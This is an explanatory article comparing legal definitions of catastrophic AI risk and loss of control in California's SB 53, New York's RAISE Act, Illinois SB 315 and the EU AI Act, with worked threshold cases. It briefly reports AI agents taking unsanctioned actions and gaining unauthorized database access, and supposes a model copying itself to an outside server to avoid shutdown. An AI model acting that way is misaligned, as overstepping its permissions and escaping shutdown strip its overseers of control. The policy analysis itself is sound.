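# Legal and policy definitions of catastrophic AI risk and loss of control

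## What a legal definition of AI catastrophe does

Since 2023, governments, expert panels and AI companies have defined the worst harms that advanced AI might cause, and the situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about "catastrophic risk". The European Union's AI Act contains special rules for models that carry "systemic risk". Several AI companies publish safety frameworks that explain which dangerous capabilities the companies test for and what they do if they find one. These frameworks often focus on "severe harm". International declarations also mention catastrophe, but they are not binding.

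In a binding law, the wording of the definition determines whether a company has to publish, test, report or pay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the first American state law aimed specifically at the most advanced AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The act, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), attaches several duties and protections to the term "catastrophic risk". A large developer, one whose corporate group took in more than $500 million the year before, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. Roughly every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment that concerns its internal use of its models. No developer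 may make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Safety staff who warn of a danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk" are protected against retaliation. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and the definition of such an incident includes a catastrophic risk that has come true.

SB 53 requires testing only indirectly. It prescribes no particular test, but a large developer has to describe how it assesses its models and can face a penalty if it breaks its own framework, so a company that has promised to test has to do so. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The violations are failures to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the framework. Causing a catastrophe is not a violation, so victims and prosecutors would have to use other laws, which SB 53 leaves unchanged.

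### The five elements of a definition

A legal definition of AI catastrophe has five parts: the size of the harm, its cause, the causal link to the developer, the exclusions, and the duty that the definition triggers. SB 53 sets the size at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property loss, from a single incident. The harm must result from expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

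Under the statute, a risk must meet both the size and the cause requirements to be catastrophic, which is easy to miss. A model that gives expert help with a chemical weapon, for example, creates a catastrophic risk only if that help could foreseeably contribute to harm above the numerical threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer lists the casualty and dollar figures and help with a biological weapon as separate items, as though either were enough. On that reading, a company deciding what to assess would have to treat every weapons-related capability as catastrophic.

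A few words about causation can greatly change what a definition covers. California requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's conduct "will materially contribute" to the harm. The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature first passed was stricter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it required that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, that the developer's actions be a "substantial factor" in it, and that nobody could reasonably have prevented it otherwise. The same conduct could therefore have met California's test but not New York's.

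Exclusions narrow what the other elements of a definition cover. California's include information available elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and falls in share value. Most were added late, and a California State Assembly committee analysis lists them among the bill's amendments, along with a change that merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk".

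As for the duty, the three state laws make a neat comparison because they hold the other elements nearly constant. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's alert, calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York, and a reading of the statutes side by side bears that out. What follows from the definition varies a good deal:

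- A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten this to 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- The highest penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.
- New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement and share the cost of administering the law. Illinois alone requires a yearly audit by an independent third party.

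The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have gone further, barring developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Critical harm" was the bill's term for its worst category of harm. A definition attached to a ban on release needs to be far more precise than one attached to a duty to publish, because a company that misjudges it loses a product.

### Frontier models, general-purpose models and training compute

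These elements matter only if the law covers the model in question. The broadest category is the general-purpose AI model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal concept to the EU AI Act of 2024. Such a model is trained on a very large amount of data, can do many different tasks competently, and can be built into other companies' products. The American state laws use "foundation model" for much the same thing. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than a set amount of computation.

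An AI model of this sort is a huge collection of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. In California, New York and Illinois, the threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any further training after the original run. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to reach it.

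The EU's figure is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators may judge with benchmarks and other technical tools. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The state laws contain no such capability test, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under them, however dangerous it is.

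Critics had already raised this problem with SB 1047, the California bill that came before SB 53. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports the objection that a fixed threshold would become outdated, catching routine models as computing got cheaper and missing smaller ones that reached worrying capabilities through efficient training. The expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing the bill took a similar view. According to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, its members wanted regulators to consider risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint" as well as its size.

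The legislature kept the compute threshold anyway, and its instructions to the California Department of Technology show why. The department must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether a company can know before training begins that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on all three, while a capability threshold does badly on the first because nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. The department can only advise. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation, but the legislature removed that power.

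For now, the 10^26 threshold separates a small group of developers from everyone else. Schwab and colleagues found that Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, which both train general-purpose models, fell below it on third-party estimates as of July 2026. SB 53's scope varies by provision. Its whistleblower chapter repeats the definition of catastrophic risk with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model", so employees of a frontier developer can also report risks from its smaller models. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a company with a frontier model and modest revenue must report incidents but isn't subject to the fines.

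### Why lawmakers define a risk

Most law about disasters applies after someone has been harmed, when a court decides who pays. A duty to prevent disasters has to bind the company before any harm occurs, so it needs a term for something that has not happened yet. This is why the state laws define catastrophic *risk*. A developer must assess whether its model could contribute to mass casualties, and it breaks the law if it skips the assessments it has promised, even if the model never harms anyone.

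The case for acting this early rests on the speed of the technology. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, a group that the Carnegie Endowment brought together, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who move too soon may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait for proof may leave the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma because it mainly produces information about risks that legislators can use later. They also point out that some of these risks are no longer hypothetical, as models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Schwab and colleagues cite a count by the UK's AI Security Institute of nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action. Those events came nowhere near 50 casualties, so a law that applied only after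 harm on that scale would not have covered them.

Most places still generally wait for harm to occur before enforcing rules on AI. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, which exclude the United States and China, prohibitions target what a person does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. They conclude that enforcement there "waits on harm". Only 22 percent of the provisions they found are in binding law.

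The drawback of defining a risk is that someone has to estimate it, whereas deaths can be counted after a disaster. Under SB 53, the developer makes that estimate. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, argues that companies' own risk reports consistently understate threats and omit important information. His post offers little evidence for "consistently", but the structural concern is sound because the developer has the most to lose from a high estimate. The governor's advisers seem to agree. On November 18, 2026, Newsom published recommendations that, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), would have the state write baseline safety standards and require independent testing. They would also let the state order the emergency shutdown of a model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature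 has not acted on these proposals.

### The texts and their status

New York's law changed the most during the legislative process. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the first version on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one based on California's definitions. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

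| Date | Text | Central term | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, from the first international AI safety summit | Catastrophic harm | Political statement without legal force |
| 2024 | EU AI Act | Systemic risk | In force |
| 2024 | California SB 1047 | Critical harm | Passed by the legislature, vetoed by the governor |
| September 29, 2025 | California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
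| December 19, 2025 | New York RAISE Act, first version | Critical harm | Repealed and replaced |
| March 27, 2026 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Takes effect January 1, 2027, in stages |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file disclosure statements from January 1, 2027, the start date that summaries usually give. The duty to publish a framework and the yearly audit requirement do not begin until January 1, 2028.

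Congress has passed nothing comparable. Tam's *United States*, a survey from late November 2026, describes several bipartisan bills that have not become law and a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. State definitions therefore matter beyond state borders. Capitol News Illinois reports that lawmakers promoting the bill estimated that the three states hold about 20 percent of the country's population but some 40 percent of its AI market, enough to make their rules a national standard in practice.

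### Four approaches

The state laws set a numerical threshold for harm from listed causes. A court can count casualties and dollars and check a cause against the list, but this approach works poorly for harm that builds up slowly or has an unlisted cause. Schwab and colleagues draw on a comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act by Gomez and others, who found no mechanism for adding together related incidents that each fall below the threshold.

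European legislators defined "systemic risk" broadly, to include effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, without setting a casualty threshold. This definition can cover damage that a list of specific harms would miss, but it leaves companies less sure what qualifies.

A definition can also treat loss of control as a condition in itself. Schwab and colleagues, following the International AI Safety Report and a 2025 policy meeting called the Athens Roundtable, apply the term to systems that people cannot reliably control, correct, interrupt or shut down, even if nobody is hurt. They include systems that resist oversight or recursively improve themselves. The state laws instead list escape from control as one of several causes, and count it as a catastrophic risk only when it could lead to harm above the numerical threshold.

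Finally, a developer can set a capability threshold, a level of skill at some dangerous task that triggers extra safeguards once a model reaches it. Companies can test for this before release, whereas a death toll is known only after the harm. The state laws rely on these thresholds, requiring a large developer's framework to describe the ones it uses to identify a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus forming around such published frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The weakness of this approach is that the company writes the threshold and may change it, provided that it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

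Suppose a company has trained only one model, using 3 × 10^25 operations, and during a test the model copies itself to an outside server where the engineers cannot switch it off. It does no damage. Under SB 53, the company has nothing to report, because the law does not count its model as a frontier model. Under the EU AI Act, the model was already presumed to have systemic risk before the test. By the Athens Roundtable's standard, people have lost control of it. The company's own framework applies only if it includes a threshold for self-copying.

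## Casualty and dollar thresholds in American state laws

California, New York and Illinois share a definition of catastrophic risk that combines thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured and $1 billion in losses with a short list of causes. The best argument for this approach is that people who disagree on other questions can still check whether a case fits. After a disaster, a court can count the casualties and add up the losses. Beforehand, a company can rule out most of what its models do, since a chatbot that gives wrong tax advice or insults a customer would not cause close to 50 casualties. The thresholds also prevent an attorney general from treating an embarrassing product failure as a catastrophe just by describing it in strong terms.

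The thresholds exclude small harms from listed causes, such as a model stealing $40 from one bank account, and the list excludes large accidents in which a model played some other part, such as a plane crash that investigators traced to code a model had written. Legislative staff defended both limits in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on July 16, 2025. They expected the high threshold to capture "only the most dire situations". On the causes, they followed the recommendation of Governor Newsom's expert group to look at marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. They wrote that each item on the list used to take an expert. A search engine can lead someone to papers about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can combine what is in them and guide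 a user through making one.

The vetoed SB 1047 defined critical harm more loosely than SB 53 does. According to a summary by Inside Global Tech, a blog run by the law firm Covington & Burling, its definition ended with other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity". SB 53 has no such clause, so the legislature would have to add any new kind of disaster to the list. That is a drawback, but it gives companies a boundary they can plan around, and they seem to have accepted it. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published a second analysis with long extracts from a letter by the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups. In those extracts, the groups object to the revenue threshold, the reporting deadline and the fines, but not to the harm thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

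### SB 53's definition, phrase by phrase

The definition in AGORA's archived copy of SB 53 is one long sentence, and nearly every phrase in it narrows the law's scope.

The definition begins with "a foreseeable and material risk". In ordinary legal use, a foreseeable danger is one that a careful company could have anticipated, and a material one is large enough to matter to a decision. The legislature defined neither word and set no probability. The definition is therefore precise about the size of the harm but vague about its likelihood, which can produce odd results. Suppose one developer's model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to 5,000 deaths, and another's is almost certain to contribute to exactly 50. The expected toll is five deaths for the first and about 50 for the second. The second can't be a catastrophic risk because exactly 50 deaths falls short of the threshold,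 but the first can if one in a thousand counts as material.

The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A company can therefore create a catastrophic risk with a model it never releases, for example by storing the weights so carelessly that a weapons program could steal them.

The developer's conduct must also be such that it "will materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the only or main cause. This matters most for weapons, where a person always acts between the model and the victims. SB 1047 used two other tests in turn. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version from 2024 covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The later version, in Inside Global Tech's summary, covered harms "caused or materially enabled" by the model.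 New York's first RAISE bill used a "substantial factor" test.

These formulas can lead to different results. Suppose a chemist could have made a nerve agent alone but finishes three weeks sooner with a model's help. Under the early SB 1047 wording, the developer has a good defense because the attack would not have been much harder without the model. Under SB 53, a prosecutor can argue that the model's expert help contributed materially to the deaths by shortening the work. The exclusion for information available elsewhere restores part of the developer's defense, but only if the chemist could have found substantially the same information from another source.

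The casualty threshold is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries are added together, so one death and 50 serious injuries are enough. The opening summaries of both committee analyses describe the threshold as a number of deaths, which would be much harder to reach because attacks and accidents often injure more people than they kill. The act does not define "serious injury", and a court would probably borrow a definition from another California statute.

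To meet the dollar threshold, the harm must exceed $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property". Property can be tangible or intangible, so stolen cryptocurrency and destroyed data should count. But the wording may not cover every economic loss. Lost wages, medical bills and sales missed while a company's computers are down are not damage to property in the usual sense. If a model's cyberattack closed a major port for two weeks without breaking anything, it could cost the economy billions of dollars, and the developer could still argue that no property had been damaged or lost.

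All of this harm must arise "from a single incident". The act does not define "incident" either, but the phrase clearly rules out adding up a year's unrelated thefts by the same model to pass $1 billion.

Finally, the incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping from control, or acting without supervision to commit a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

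The list closely follows the legislature's findings at the start of the act, which mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The public record therefore explains why the legislature chose these causes, but mostly not why it chose these numbers.

### How the numbers moved

| Version | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early 2024 | "Mass casualties" from weapons | At least $500 million from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from autonomous crime |
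| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in "rights in money or property" |
| SB 53, after the July 16 hearing | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property |
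| SB 53 as enacted, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property |

In the early version of SB 1047 that the Senate Judiciary Committee described, a weapon had to cause mass casualties to meet the bill's threshold, whereas a cyberattack had to do $500 million of damage. A cyberattack that killed hundreds of people by shutting down hospitals but did less than $500 million of damage met neither test. By the time the bill, officially the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), cleared both chambers of the California Legislature on August 29, 2024, the casualty and dollar measures were alternatives, but the bill still put no number on "mass casualties".

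The July 8, 2025 text of California's SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 casualties and doubled its predecessor's dollar figure to $1 billion. Staff presented the bill as narrower than its predecessor, which fits the higher dollar figure, but they did not explain why they chose $1 billion. New York's legislature had recently passed the RAISE Act with almost the same thresholds, "100 or more" casualties and "at least" $1 billion, where California required more than each. The similarity is probably not a coincidence, and it may fully explain California's choice.

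California then halved its casualty figure without giving a public reason. In the July analysis, staff defended the 100-person threshold in one sentence, but a marked-up copy of the bill 13 pages later replaced 100 with 50. Staff said the mark-up contained "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments" and discussed changes to company revenue, shutdown capability, audits, reporting times and fines, but not the casualty number. According to FastDemocracy's bill history, the Assembly amended the bill on July 17, the day after the hearing. At least one outside summary, MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, still gives the 100-person figure.

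Lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 widened the definition while the sponsors were narrowing much of the rest of the bill. Because the property threshold stayed at $1 billion, the change also doubled the property damage treated as equivalent to one casualty, from $10 million to $20 million. Nobody involved described it as a decision about that ratio.

The same amendments dropped "rights in money" and defined property as "tangible or intangible". Staff gave no reason for this either. It probably changed little, since a bank balance is intangible property. The September analysis uses the new phrase in its summary of the bill and the old one in its commentary, as if staff saw no difference between them.

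Deleting five words had a larger effect. In July the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but by September 5 it had to arise from a single incident. FastDemocracy records two sets of amendments in between, on September 2 and September 5. The changes were so extensive that the bill had to go back to the committee. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, opened the new hearing by noting that the bill had been "substantially amended on the Assembly floor", according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). In their September analysis, committee staff attributed the bill's narrowing to "opposition concerns" and listed a general "narrowing and refining" of definitions. They did not discuss the deleted words, so this is the closest thing to a stated reason for the single-incident rule.

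The list of causes narrowed in the same period. The July version included any model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", which would have covered a criminal gang using a model as a hacking assistant. The enacted version covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. The July version also covered any "serious or violent felony" committed with "limited human intervention", while the enacted version names four crimes and sets a stricter test of autonomy.

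In July, staff proposed tiered fines, with the heaviest for a company that knowingly broke the law and thereby created a danger of death, serious injury or catastrophic risk. The thresholds in the definition would also have helped to set the size of the penalty. The legislature later dropped the tiers, and the size of a fine now depends on how severe the violation is.

New York adopted California's numbers when it rewrote the RAISE Act in March 2026. The amendment lowered the number of casualties needed for a catastrophe from 100 to 51 and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. Governor Hochul's published objection to the original act concerned what companies had to do, and she gave no separate reason for lowering the casualty threshold. The Illinois General Assembly then used California's definition almost word for word, including the phrase "expert-level assistance" and the single-incident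 requirement.

Nobody in Sacramento explained the 50-person figure, which is now in three state laws. The lack of explanation doesn't make it harder to tell whether an event has harmed more than 50 people. But if a legislator proposes 20 people instead, or 500, the defenders of 50 can't cite any study or reasoning from 2025. They can say only that it is a round number, that companies have accepted it, and that it would be inconvenient for states to use different numbers.

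California has no routine for revisiting its harm thresholds. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine the companies and models subject to the law, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk". The $1 billion threshold is also not adjusted for inflation, so its real value will gradually fall. At 3 percent annual inflation, $1 billion in 2035 would buy what about $744 million bought in 2025. Starting January 1, 2029, Illinois's emergency management agency must publish a yearly report that can recommend updates to any part of the state's act, including its harm thresholds.

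### Five worked cases

The definition concerns a risk, so the actual toll does not determine whether it is met. A toxin release that injures ten people may still have carried a foreseeable danger of killing thousands. For simplicity, the harm described in each case below is assumed to be the worst the developer could have foreseen.

In a hypothetical case, a man with no training uses a frontier model's expert guidance to make a toxin and releases it in a shopping center, injuring 60 people and killing none. This meets California's definition if at least 51 of the injuries are serious, because the release is clearly a single incident and the definition covers expert help with a chemical or biological weapon. If 15 of the victims had only a few hours of nausea, at most 45 injuries would be serious and the case would not meet the definition. Even 60 serious injuries would have been too few under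 SB 53's text of July 8, 2025 and under the first RAISE Act. Under SB 1047, lawyers would have had to argue about whether 60 injured people amount to "mass casualties".

If a model acting without human oversight attacked a regional power grid, causing 45 deaths and $900 million in property damage, the incident would reach 90 percent of each threshold but meet neither. The law requires meeting at least one threshold, so coming close to both is not enough.

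A legislature could instead have added the fractions of the two thresholds and covered any event with a total above 1. This attack would have scored 1.8. Adding the fractions would be fairer to victims of disasters that cause both casualties and financial losses, but it would openly assign a dollar value to a casualty, which lawmakers tend to avoid. The $900 million alone would have qualified under SB 1047.

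An attack that kills 45 people will usually also seriously injure at least six others, which brings the count to the required 51. No one could honestly forecast a worst case of 45 deaths and rule out 51. A developer that foresaw such an attack should therefore have treated it as a catastrophic risk. Falling short of the threshold would matter mostly afterwards, when the company and the state had to decide whether such a risk had materialized.

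Three linked incidents that kill 20 people each are the hardest of the five cases, and the outcome depends on what "incident" means. On a strict reading, there are three separate incidents, each with far fewer than 50 deaths, and the total of 60 is irrelevant. The act has no rule for adding related incidents together, and the drafting history supports the strict reading. Lawmakers deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which described linked events exactly, and courts often infer from a deletion that lawmakers meant to leave something out.

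There is a respectable argument that deaths in separate places can count as one incident under SB 53. The statute refers to an incident "involving a frontier model doing" something on its list. Suppose a single conversation gives a group a working recipe for a toxin, and the group releases it in three cities, killing 60 people. The model gave its expert help once, so all the deaths arguably arise from one incident. SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". The argument is fairly strong for one group with one recipe, but much weaker if three strangers got help in separate conversations, or if a model attacked three hospitals several weeks apart.

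Under the text adopted on July 17, 2025, the recipe group's case would have met the definition without any of this, because 60 deaths in one scheme exceeded the new threshold of 50. Under the July 8 text, 60 deaths would have been too few. The July 17 wording was the only version that clearly covered this case, and it lasted about seven weeks.

If a widely used model gave wrong advice about drug doses and 200 people died, the toll would be almost four times the threshold, but the case would fall outside SB 53's definition because bad medical advice is not a listed cause. A doctor who carelessly gave the same advice might face a negligence suit or a manslaughter charge, but neither is on California's list of crimes. Deaths that followed separate conversations over several months would also be hard to treat as a single incident. A prosecutor could have argued under SB 1047 that the deaths were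 a grave harm of comparable severity, whereas under SB 53 the families would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

A separate section of California's SB 53 provides that loss of value of equity is not damage to property. If a model with no human supervision broke into a large bank and corrupted its records, the repairs cost $300 million, and the bank's market value fell by $5 billion, California would count at most the $300 million. Without the exclusion, the $5 billion would have been a serious problem for developers, since shares are intangible property. The exclusion is sensible in that share prices can drop on a rumor and recover within a week.

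The exclusion is also narrower than a general rule about financial markets. If the model had instead stolen $1.2 billion worth of shares from customers' accounts, the owners would have lost the shares themselves, and theft is a listed cause. If its attack on the bank had caused a $5 billion fall in the value of government bonds, the exclusion would not clearly apply, because bonds are debt and the section mentions only equity.

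## "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

SB 53 would not cover the 200 deaths from wrong drug doses in the earlier example, because bad medical advice is not a listed cause. The EU AI Act has no list of causes, so a European regulator could start from the deaths and ask whether the model had a significant effect on public health. The regulator could take the same approach to a disaster that nobody imagined when the Act passed, such as a run on several banks after a model invented and spread a rumor about them.

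Recital 110 of the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives examples of systemic risk that range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content. The words "include, but are not limited to" keep the list open, which suits a technology whose abilities often surprise its developers. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, needs no new law to treat election interference as a systemic risk, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 before anyone could treat it as a catastrophic one.

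### The wording of Article 3(65)

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" (European Commission, *Article 3*). The risk must have a significant impact on the EU's single market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, left this definition unchanged, according to a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026).

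The definition contains no casualty or dollar figure. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. SB 53's thresholds exclude a model that is almost certain to contribute to exactly 50 deaths, as well as the power-grid attack that killed 45 people and did $900 million in damage. The EU definition has no such cutoffs, but a company cannot tell from the text whether, say, 20 foreseeable deaths would be "significant".

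The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Read literally, this relative definition always covers the most advanced model, even if it is harmless, and eventually stops covering older models that have not become any safer. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that the group of covered models may change as the technology advances and society adapts to it.

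The words "specific to" are harder to interpret. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sets out three readings. On the strictest, a whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, must be absent from weaker models. Almost nothing would qualify, since older models can help with cyberattacks too. On the middle reading, the risk may exist in weaker models but must be significantly greater in the most advanced ones. On the loosest, the risk only has to come from something advanced models can do, including ordinary abilities such as writing text.

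Hacker and colleagues would prefer the loosest reading but conclude that the middle one is the law. They point out that Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if the term included routine text generation. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) also describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. The middle reading resembles the idea of marginal risk that California's legislative staff adopted, except that the comparison is with weaker AI models instead of search engines.

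In the case of the 200 deaths, the danger is not specific to the most advanced models if older and cheaper ones give wrong doses at least as often. The number of deaths does not change this. Hacker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about false statements in general. They report that error rates tend to fall as models improve, citing one study that found rates of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. They see only a "narrow road" to covering such errors, which is to argue that a better model phrases its mistakes more convincingly, so people are more likely to act on them. Without evidence for this, the drug-dose case could fall outside the EU definition as well as California's, though for a different reason.

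The last condition is that the risk can spread through the value chain. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research center on regulation, describes this chain as three layers: companies that make models, companies that build systems on them, and organizations that use those systems. A flaw in one model can pass into thousands of products. The condition fits biased hiring tools well, but it is harder to apply to weapons. If one person uses one chatbot to make a toxin, the harm spreads through a population, but only one product in the value chain is involved. The best answer is that the risk only has to be *able* to spread through the chain, and any product built on the model could give the same help.

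### Classifying a model

Besides the capability test, which a model is presumed to meet above 10^25 operations, *Article 51* lets the European Commission designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those the test covers. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

The Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII when it designates a model as having systemic risk. In the 2024 text, these include the size of the model and of its training data, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many business and end users it has. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Neither this figure nor the compute threshold measures harm.

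*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that its model will meet it. The two weeks can therefore start before the model exists. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer must prove this, or the classification stands.

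It is less clear what kind of argument could succeed. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model with dangerous abilities but near-perfect guardrails should escape classification, because the Act is aimed at systemic risk, and high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for that risk. Article 52 partly supports them, since it allows for a model that has the capabilities without the risk. But according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects developers to base their case on the model's capabilities. An argument about guardrails would probably be hard to make on that basis, because guardrails limit what a model will do for users without removing its capabilities.

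CERRE questions whether training compute is a sufficient, "or even necessary", measure of a model's risk. The objection is weaker against the EU than against the three American states, because a European developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. The state laws allow neither. But the EU's corrections work only if the developer thinks a challenge is worth making or the Commission notices the smaller model.

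The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of regulation adopted under powers granted in the main law. Article 51 requires this when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models that carry systemic risk.

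### Duties and penalties

Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires the developer of a model classified as posing systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. The developer must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

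The main difference from SB 53 is the duty to mitigate. A developer can comply with the California law by publishing an honest account of a catastrophic risk and following a weak framework, but it violates the EU law if it accurately describes a systemic risk and does nothing to reduce it. The EU definition therefore determines which risks companies must reduce as well as which they must disclose, yet it is vaguer than the definition California uses for disclosure alone.

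Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission also runs a complaints channel under Article 89(2) for companies that build products on another company's model and believe its developer has broken the rules. The article does not give members of the public harmed by a model the same right to complain.

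Whether the Commission will use its full powers against the largest developers depends on politics as well as law. Schwab and colleagues summarize the argument of one critic, Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile and notes that the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of the Act. However, the delays that the July 2026 amendments addressed concerned "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, which fall under a separate part of the Act.

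### The Code of Practice and its four specified risks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a procedure for applying the definition. Outside experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary for developers. Hacker and colleagues write that signatories are presumed to comply with the Act, but the Code states that it is a guide for demonstrating compliance and that following it is not "conclusive evidence".

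Every signatory to the Code must assess four "specified" risks. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. All but harmful manipulation resemble causes listed in California's SB 53, although the Code treats loss of control as a risk in its own right. The four risks include no equivalent of SB 53's murder, assault, extortion and theft by an unsupervised model.

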